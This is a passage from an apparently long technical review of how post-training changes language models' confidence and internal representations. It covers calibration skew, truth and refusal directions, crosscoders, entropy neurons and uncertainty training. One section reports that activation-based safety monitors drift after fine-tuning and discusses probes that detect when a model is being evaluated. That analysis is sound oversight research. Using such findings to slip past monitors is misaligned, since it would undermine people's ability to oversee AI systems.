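Post-training lowered the skew in every Qwen model and raised it in every Llama model. Cho and Koshiyama write that post-training sets the sign of the bias, but the table supports a narrower claim. The direction of the change is consistent within each family, while the final sign also depends on where the base model started. (An eleventh pair, from Mistral, is hard to interpret because only 11% of the base model's responses were usable. For the two larger Llama base models, the figure was around 60%.)

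Rescaling the log-odds of these estimates can't change the sign of the skew in any one scenario. The skew is positive exactly when the log-odds of the two answers add up to more than zero, and multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of their sum. Adding a constant to both can change the sign. The results are therefore evidence against pure temperature scaling, but a Platt-style shift might explain many of them. A general tendency to state higher probabilities would also raise the skew without making the model more optimistic. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave average estimates above 50% for both success and failure.

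Sharpening could also affect the numbers a model writes, by moving its average estimate toward its most likely one. Cho and Koshiyama found that changing the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 moved the skew by at most one point in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models are post-trained and their answers may already be very concentrated, so the same check on base models would be more informative.

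### Predicting human choices

Post-trained models are worse than base models at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They gave each model transcripts of the experiments and measured the log loss of its predictions of participants' choices. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

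Log loss penalizes overconfidence, so sharpening alone could produce this result. If people choose the left option 60% of the time and a base model predicts exactly that, its log loss is 0.67 nats. At a temperature of 1/4, the predicted probability of "left" rises to 84% and the loss rises to 0.83 nats. The model's most likely answer is still "left", which is right 60% of the time.

Binz and colleagues used this difference to test whether post-training only made the models more deterministic. If it had, the models' accuracy at guessing each choice should have held steady or improved. It didn't, so they conclude that greater determinism can't be the only cause. Accuracy is stronger evidence against rescaling than log loss alone, because it depends only on which option gets the highest probability. A shifted bias toward certain responses could still explain some of the changes, since it would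 also affect the top answer.

The gap was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce the shortcuts and errors in human reasoning, while post-training replaces them with correct answers. That would be a reordering, useful for most purposes. Fine-tuning can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from such experiments, predicted human choices better even on new tasks.

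### Reordered answers and unchanged representations

Both the changed top answers and the RL model's token choices are hard to explain with a single temperature. But post-training can change how a model ranks answers without changing its representations. Suppose a network's last layer contains two features for each river, one for its length and one for how often it comes up in text. The Volga has values of 1 and 0, and the Danube has 0 and 0.8. If the readout gives length a weight of 1 and frequency a weight of 2, the Danube leads by 1.6 to 1. If post-training swaps the two weights, the Volga leads by 2 to 0.8, even though the features haven't changed.

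A model's performance can change without any change to its weights. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start its answers with "Alright", it solved about a third more problems. Some of the differences between a base model and an assistant may likewise arise because they start their answers with different words, and so reach different answers from the same stored information.

A perfect temperature fit would be equally inconclusive, because post-training could rearrange the internal activations and adjust the readout to compensate, leaving the answers in the same order. Researchers have to compare the activations themselves to find out whether the representations changed.

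## Comparing the representations of base and post-trained models

To test whether post-training changed a model's representations, researchers run the base and post-trained models on the same text and compare their activations. Post-training usually doesn't change the architecture, so each layer in one model corresponds to the same layer in the other. The result depends on what the researchers measure, because two sets of activations can be alike in one respect and different in another.

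### Three ways to compare activations

Suppose a toy network represents each statement with two activations. In the base model, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). After post-training, they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1) respectively, so the arrangement has rotated by 90 degrees.

New probes trained on each checkpoint both separate true from false statements perfectly, because each can use whichever direction carries the difference. A probe trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the post-trained model fails, because it relies on the first coordinate, which is now always zero. A measure of overall geometry based on the distances between statements shows no change, because rotation preserves those distances.

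| Comparison | What a change means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New probe on each checkpoint | The property has become easier or harder to decode | A rotated representation |
| Base-model probe applied to the assistant | The direction or threshold that separated the classes no longer fits | Whether another direction still carries the information |
| Overall geometry | The inputs have a different arrangement relative to one another | A change confined to a feature with little variance |

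None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the information to produce its answers. Researchers have to test that by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

### Facts and truth in Llama 3.1

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 8B base model with Meta's Instruct version and with the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, and repeats the tests on Mistral 7B.

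The researchers first looked for where each model retrieves a fact. After four labeled examples, the model had to mark a statement as TRUE or FALSE. They ran a false statement ("The city of Seattle is in France") but replaced the activations at one token and one layer with those from a matching true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"). If this raised the log-odds of "TRUE", that position carried information about the fact. Repeating the replacement at every token and layer produced a map for each model.

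The base and Instruct maps had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. In both models, the important positions were the subject, the object and the last token. The correlation is probably inflated, because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and the resulting large blank areas count as agreement. On some datasets, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 at a single position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

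Two networks can also retrieve a fact in the same place but store it in different forms. To check this, Du and colleagues moved activations between models. The base model's activations almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the post-trained models' activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training kept the old representations of knowledge and developed new ones. The asymmetry is good evidence that the representations changed, though the new ones could be the same facts in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

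For truth itself, they subtracted the average activations of false statements from those of true ones:

$$\mathbf{t} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}_{\text{false}}).$$

A probe then estimates the probability that a statement with activations $\mathbf{h}$ is true as $\sigma(\mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{t})$. They computed $\mathbf{t}$ on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

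| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's truth direction works about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction does. This is strong evidence that post-training did not replace the base model's direction.

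In the cities row, the base probe was much more accurate on the Instruct model than on the base model, which is odd. Post-training may have moved true and false statements further apart along an existing direction. But the probe as defined has no adjustable threshold, so post-training could also have raised its accuracy by shifting every statement along $\mathbf{t}$, without ranking true statements above false ones any more reliably. The AUC would distinguish these possibilities, but the table gives only accuracy.

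Du and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects answers. They added $\mathbf{t}$ to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the answers moved as a share of the largest possible change. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction produced a share of 0.90 on cities, compared with 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction. The two differed by no more than 0.04 on any dataset. The Instruct model's later layers therefore respond to the base model's truth direction, although this doesn't prove that they rely on it without intervention.

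The results for refusing harmful requests were different. The refusal direction in the base model had little in common with the one in the post-trained models, and it generally didn't work well for steering them. Post-training seems to have changed the representation behind refusal much more than the one behind truth. This is plausible, since developers explicitly train assistants to refuse. (Du and colleagues also looked at neurons that regulate confidence, which had changed little.)

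### Decodable information and the model's answers

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured probe accuracy alongside the model's answers. Their prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for the task paired with one of the names. The pairs are random on every trial, so the model can't answer from what it learned in pretraining. They tested whether a probe could decode the right task from the activations at the end of the question.

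In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the number of wrong answers out of 400 from 194 to 58. DPO and RLVR lowered it only slightly further, to 49 and 48. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then leveled off.

Even in the base model, the probe could often decode the right task when the model named a different one. SFT seems to have made this information easier to decode and led the model to use more of it. The correlation between the model's ranking of the tasks and the probe's rose from 0.37 to 0.67. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the comparison can't establish when the representation formed. Others can't yet reproduce the post-training figures from their public files.

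Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on code, an Olmo 3 7B model's accuracy with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, but there was no detectable trend in the accuracy of a probe trained afresh at each step.

I think the evidence is too thin to conclude that the representation survived and the readout got worse. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the fall in accuracy is only about two standard errors, and failing to detect a trend in the probe does not show that it stayed constant. In another of the paper's comparisons during code training, the accuracy of the refitted probe did fall, from 0.864 to 0.792.

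When a probe outperforms the model's own answers, it is also easy to assume that the network lost the information somewhere between its activations and its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a neat counterexample. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the logits for the two answers be

$$(0,\; Z - 2).$$

The second logit is either −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the activations could get all of those cases right, but the logits also contain the answer, because −1 always means that $Z = 1$. Adding 1.5 to the second logit removes every error, which shows that the model's sensitivity was already perfect and only its criterion was wrong.

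One study tested for a real loss of information by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the logits of the candidate answers. On the 193 questions that a fully trained Pythia 1.4B base model got wrong, the decoder trained on activations had no detectable advantage. The sample is small, but the test is useful, and researchers could run it after each stage of post-training.

### Probes that stop working

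Ravulapalli and Chadha also kept a base-model probe fixed during reinforcement learning on code, to detect changes in the representations that refitting would hide. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, about twice the drop of the refitted probe. They warn against splitting the decline between rotation and lost information, since a simple probe might miss information that is still there.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found the same kind of drift in models that were already assistants. Duan trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information, then updated the models and applied the old probes. The probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, and in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.

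Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. In a further test, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the activations, without new labels. Realignment could not have worked if fine-tuning had erased the information, so in those cases the information must have moved.

How far a direction moves depends on the property it represents. Large drops affected 57% of the private-information probes but only 8% of the probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones. These results are compatible with what Du and colleagues found about refusal, because turning a base model into an assistant may change a direction a lot while later fine-tuning leaves it mostly in place.

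*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares the directions of probes for whether the model is being tested, at successive stages of Olmo post-training. The directions after SFT, DPO and the final Think stage were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was lower, at 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. The direction changed substantially, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The paper's interpretation that post-training stabilized a direction already present in the base model therefore seems fair. Nearly all of the change happened between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, as it did for probe accuracy in OLMo 2.

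### Measures of overall geometry

A common way to compare whole sets of activations is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other.

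*PRISM* (2026) applied CKA to a pipeline in which reinforcement learning followed mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. CKA between the representations before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 for three models and three kinds of input. Almost all of the change in geometry came from mid-training. A comparison that starts after mid-training would miss this change. A similar problem arises with Olmo 3, because its base training already included instruction data.

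A CKA of 0.998 still leaves room for an important change. Suppose the activations consist of two uncorrelated features, one with 95% of the variance and the other with 5%. If training deleted the smaller one entirely, CKA would be

$$\frac{0.95}{\sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.9986.$$

In real models, the directions with little variance matter a lot. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, removed the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo 2 7B's representations. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell slightly, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%.

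Their main subject was how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the measure they use, called RankMe, is

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

RankMe is about 3.3 when four directions hold 50, 25, 15 and 10% of the variance, and 4 when they hold equal shares. The researchers also fitted a power law, $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, to the variances. A larger $\alpha$ means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions.

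On the Tülu 3.1 8B models, RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. Li and colleagues call the rise "entropy-seeking" and the fall "compression-seeking". Entropy here describes how variance is spread over directions in activation space, and does not directly measure how a model spreads probability over answers. The two can move in opposite directions. Parikh found that in the closely related Tülu 3 8B, answer entropy fell by one bit at SFT, which Li and colleagues class as entropy-seeking.

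A possible explanation is that the SFT model represents more distinctions between prompts, which would raise RankMe, while giving a more predictable answer to each one. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did connect RLVR's compression with less varied solutions, though they describe the link as correlational. On a set of competition math problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR did better than its DPO starting point with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256. RankMe doesn't measure which directions gained or lost variance, so two models with the same score could represent entirely different things.

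### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can compare what the two models' activations contain by using a sparse autoencoder to break them into smaller pieces. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as a topic or a tone. If a dictionary trained on the base model also reconstructs the post-trained model's activations well, the two models probably use mostly the same features.

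A dictionary trained on a base model often works on the post-trained model too. On Mistral 7B Instruct, replacing one middle layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the prediction loss from 1.70 to 1.80 with a base-model dictionary, and to 1.78 with one trained on the Instruct model itself. The base dictionary explained 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for the Instruct dictionary. These figures exclude a small number of unusually large activations that the base dictionary couldn't reconstruct. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during post-training.

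*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens instead of generating text strictly from left to right. Base-model dictionaries worked well on the instruction-tuned version at five layers but not at the deepest layer tested. The last layers are closest to the output, so a change in readout could well appear there first.

A dictionary trained only on the base model can reconstruct the post-trained model's activations well even if post-training added a few new features. The dictionary has no entries for those features, but if they are rarely active, missing them would hardly affect the average loss.

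### Crosscoders and their artifacts

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a way to look for new features directly. A crosscoder trains one dictionary on both models at once. Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ for a given text but a separate direction in each model. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

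If $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ has length zero, the crosscoder does not use the feature in the base model, so post-training appears to have added it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to the base model, and a similar number were exclusive to the post-trained model. Nearly all the others had closely aligned directions in both models. But for a few thousand shared features, the two directions had little or negative correlation, and the researchers suspect that the post-trained model uses those concepts in a new way. They presented these results as preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the features exclusive to one model.

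Some apparently new features were artifacts of the method. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two problems with the training penalty, which for each feature is its activation times the combined length of its two directions.

They call one of the problems complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature really has strength $a$ in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $u$. In a simplified case with a single feature, training minimizes

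$$(a - u)^2 + \lambda u,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best choice is $u = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that has strength 2 in the assistant gets 1.5. If it has strength 0.4 in the base model, it gets nothing there and appears to be exclusive to the assistant. Post-training has only made it five times stronger, but the crosscoder presents it as new.

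The other problem, latent decoupling, arises when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with different features in the two models. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to a different model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect these errors, they measured how well each chat-only feature could account for what the crosscoder had reconstructed in the base model and for what it had missed. In Gemma 2 2B, most chat-only features failed this test. An alternative, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features per batch of text. It produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed.

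Among the features that passed, some detect false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or particular reasons to refuse. To test whether such features affect the output, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Early in a response, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features they compared closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions (measured by KL divergence), while the other half closed 6%.

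About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens worked about as well as adding the most chat-specific features everywhere. Some of the apparently new representations may therefore come from the network learning what the markers mean, much as some of the entropy lost at SFT came from learning the format.

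Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an old one that is now active in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that exclusive features also tend to mix several unrelated meanings. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models at once, so when the dictionary is too small, an exclusive feature has to represent more concepts to reduce the error enough to be learned. Designating some features as shared and giving them a lower sparsity penalty made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. It is still unclear whether the exclusive features reflect real differences in how the models compute.

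### How much two runs of the same training differ

Post-training the same base model twice with the same recipe but different random seeds will produce two models that differ. We should attribute a change to the recipe only if it is larger than the difference between those two models. Most comparisons of base and post-trained models use one checkpoint per stage, so they lack this baseline.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two models' representations. It uses sparse autoencoders at two layers of Qwen3 1.7B to list the 10,000 pairs of features that are most strongly active together in each model. The distance is the number of pairs found in only one model's list divided by the number found in at least one. At a distance of 0.06, about 310 of the 10,000 pairs in each list are missing from the other.

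| Training | Distance from base model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO (29 steps) | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

The distance between two SFT runs was more than half the distance from either run to the base model. SFT still clearly exceeded its baseline, and did so again on Llama 3.1 8B. DPO was at the edge of its range, and GRPO was inside it.

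The number of runs limits how certain the result can be. If SFT caused no more than the usual variation, the base model would be like one more run, and any of the $k + 1$ models could equally be the odd one out. With four runs, the p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/5, however large the effect. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, all of which fell outside the range, giving a p-value of at most 1/21.

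Reinforcement learning may have changed the activations despite the GRPO result. The model got better at its task, and a change common to all the runs could still fall within the range. The training was also light, and the researchers recorded activations on general text rather than on the task. The SFT result doesn't prove that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they disrupted the features involved, so they claim only that the structure of the activations changed.

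Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, reach a compatible conclusion with a different method. They found a small subspace of activations associated with each of two bad behaviors, endless repetition and telling users what they want to hear. SFT moved these subspaces considerably. Training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model's activations entered them, or how strongly they affected the output.

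The lack of a baseline matters more for findings of difference than for findings of similarity, because random variation between runs would rarely make two models look more alike. The finding of a shared truth direction in Llama 3.1 is therefore fairly reliable, but the drift of a probe in a single reinforcement learning run could reflect random variation. The difference in refusal directions is less likely to, since Du and colleagues also found it in Qwen and Gemma models.

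## How confidence is set inside the network

A network could become more confident without changing what it represents if some part of it scaled all the logits by the same factor, as a temperature setting does. Researchers have found neurons that do roughly this. If post-training acted mainly through these neurons, it would concentrate probability on the model's top answers without changing how the model ranks them.

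### Entropy neurons

A transformer keeps a vector of activations for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the vector $\mathbf{x}$ to a standard length, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the result into logits. Leaving out constants and a centering step,

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}.$$

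Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how a few neurons in the last layer affect confidence through this step. Earlier researchers had noticed these "entropy neurons" because they have unusually large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they did nothing useful. The mechanism has four steps:

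1. The unembedding matrix almost ignores a few directions in activation space. In GPT-2 Small, there are about a dozen such directions out of 768.
2. An entropy neuron adds to the vector almost entirely in those directions, which makes the vector longer without directly favoring any token.
3. Normalization divides the whole vector by its length, so the part that determines the logits gets smaller.
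4. All the logits shrink by the same factor, as they would at a higher temperature, and entropy rises.

Suppose the part of the vector that determines the logits has length 1, and the perpendicular part, in the ignored directions, has length $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$. The whole vector then has length 4. If the entropy neurons stopped firing and the ignored part disappeared, the length would fall to 1 and every logit would quadruple. In the river example, that would raise the probability of "Volga" from 50% to 93%.

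Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting a neuron's activation to its average and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They repeated the test with the normalization scale frozen at its original value. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale greatly reduced the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

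*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports the same mechanism with a different experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalization, and disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then had no effect. The models without normalization were also overconfident.

Entropy neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. When a passage repeats, a model can usually predict the next token with near certainty. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and stopped one entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repeat. Output entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and reduced it when the model was confidently wrong.

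Entropy neurons do more than control temperature. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling them also changes whether a model answers from the prompt or from stored knowledge, and does so more than disabling random neurons. Changes in the directions they act on can reorder answers as well as rescale them. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), researchers replaced the part of the final vector that lies in those directions while holding the normalization scale fixed. In all ten models, this changed the top token more often than random changes of the same length did.

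### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move a model's predictions toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when the context gives little information about the next token. In Pythia 410M, predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies when the model was more uncertain.

A token-frequency neuron changes each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_i$. In the ideal case, with $a$ as the strength of the effect, the new probabilities are

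$$p'_i \propto p_i\, f_i^{\,a}.$$

This can change which token is most likely. Suppose a model gives a rare word a probability of 50% and a word ten times as common 40%. With $a = 0.1$, the ratio of the common word's probability to the rare word's grows by a factor of $10^{0.1} \approx 1.26$, just enough to make the common word more likely. Token-frequency neurons can therefore lower a model's confidence in a way that changing the temperature cannot.

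One such neuron in Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this happens because the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

### Entropy neurons before and after post-training

Du and colleagues, who found a shared truth direction in Llama 3.1, also checked whether post-training had changed the entropy neurons. They looked at the last layer of each model and kept the quarter of its neurons with the largest output weights. From these, they picked the ten with the lowest value of

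$$\text{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w}) = \text{Var}\left(\frac{W_U\,\mathbf{w}}{\lVert W_U\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's vector of output weights, $\lVert W_U\rVert$ stands for the length of each token's row in the matrix, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. LogitVar is low when a neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

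The researchers also compared the ratio of weight size to the logarithm of LogitVar for the neurons that the base and post-trained models shared. The last column gives the average difference as a fraction of the typical ratio.

| Base model | Compared with | Shared neurons (out of 10) | Difference in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 8 | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 10 | 0.1% |
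| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 9 | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 8 | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Instruct | 9 | 1.9% |

Two random sets of ten neurons from a layer of thousands would rarely share even one. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence.

The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that post-training left these neurons' output weights almost unchanged. How much a neuron adds to the vector also depends on how active it is, which depends on its input weights and what earlier layers compute, and the test measured neither. Suppose that, in the river example, post-training halved the entropy neurons' activity without changing their output weights. The ignored part of the vector would shrink from 3.87 to 1.94, and the whole vector from 4 to 2.18. Every logit would grow by a factor of 1.84, and the probability of the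 Volga would rise from 50% to 69%.

Some evidence suggests that the same neurons can have different effects after training. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that when GPT-2 Medium was fine-tuned with its normalization intact, the same three entropy neurons were still the strongest, but disabling them had less effect than before. The researchers suspect their fine-tuning settings caused this, and the fine-tuning wasn't assistant training, so we can't assume that post-training has the same effect. A direct test would set each entropy neuron in the assistant to the activation it has in the base model on the same text, then measure how much of the lost entropy returns.

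### Confidence in the last layers

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines where in the network overconfidence appears, using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer's activations as if the network ended there. Through roughly the first 85% of layers, the top two tokens were nearly tied and entropy was above 2 nats. Then, within three layers, the gap between their logits grew to more than 4 (odds of at least 55:1) and entropy fell almost to zero.

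Base models rarely showed such a large gap when they were wrong (97 cases, or 0.4%). Post-trained models showed it much more often, with 1,366 confident errors in Mistral 7B and 2,061 in Qwen3 14B.

This places the extra confidence late in the network, but it doesn't show that a late component only amplifies a preference formed in earlier layers. The unembedding matrix fits the final layer's activations, so applying it to an earlier layer may give a spread-out distribution only because that layer encodes the answer in a different form. The last layers could also be determining which answer ranks first as they sharpen the distribution.

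### Training a model to signal uncertainty

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained two versions of a Llama 8B assistant to report uncertainty and then looked for what changed inside the network. One version learned to give a confidence score after its answer, and the other learned to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Both started from a model that had already been through post-training, so the study doesn't compare a base model with an assistant.

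The score gave a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, where $p$ is the stated confidence. This is a version of the Brier score, so the average reward is also highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

Training reduced average stated confidence from 87% to 40% and ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In the paper's other evaluations of this model, ECE after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133. Before any correction, 88.5% of wrong answers had a confidence above 50%. Training lowered this to 3.2%, while fitting a single temperature to the original model's scores lowered it only to 69.4%. Training also raised the correlation between a question's confidence score and how often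 the model answered it correctly, from 0.18 to 0.52. Rescaling can change a correlation, but a rise this large suggests that training also improved how the scores rank questions.

The marker's reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right and using the marker doesn't affect it, the marker pays when

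$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q), \quad\text{or}\quad q < 0.57.$$

So the reward sets a criterion, and the model should use the marker whenever its chance of being right is below 57%. The results look like a shifted criterion too. Averaged over six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 46% to 82%, but the share of right answers with one rose from 3% to 36%. In signal detection terms, $d'$ fell from about 1.8 to 1.3. The model warned of many more errors, mostly because it used the marker more freely. (The comparison is rough, because before training 41% of responses had no final answer line.)

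Guo, Gu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained and original models at each token. Training on the score mainly changed the probabilities at the digit that gives the confidence, and barely changed them at a typical reasoning token. Training on the marker also changed the probabilities at the tokens around the marker.

They then compared the activations at these positions with CKA, the measure of overall geometry. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer for the score but dropped steadily in the late layers for the marker. Yet the two kinds of training had changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar parts of the network, so comparing weights alone would have missed the difference. This is another reason for caution about the entropy-neuron test.

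The researchers interpret the score as a sharper use of confidence information the model already had, and the marker as a new internal state. The first interpretation is plausible, but CKA can stay near 1 even when directions with little variance change. Replacing the activations at the confidence digit had almost no effect, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger one. This suggests that the model had computed its confidence earlier and only output it at the digit. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because they replaced the state of a single token. In other assistants, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence scores to a small set of components in the middle and late layers.

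### Predicting accuracy or concentration

A model that learns to report its confidence might be estimating whether its answer is right, or only how strongly it favors that answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two by training ten models, eight of them already post-trained, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

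Accuracy on a question was the probability the original model gave the right option. The researchers compared it with how concentrated the answer distribution was:

$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the answer entropy and $M$ the number of options. If a model gives 95% to a wrong option and divides the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is below 0.02 but its concentration is 0.82.

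Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, although the researchers now read the prediction from a probe on the final layer and not from the model's words. What the predictions followed depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Test questions | With accuracy | With concentration |
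|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the model predicted high accuracy for many wrong answers given with high confidence. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, which is chance level, even though its actual accuracy was often lower.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, and training had included one-digit addition and harder multiplication. Models trained on arithmetic followed concentration when tested on medicine or academic subjects. During training, the models learned to follow concentration early, and only later learned how accurate they were on particular questions and similar ones.

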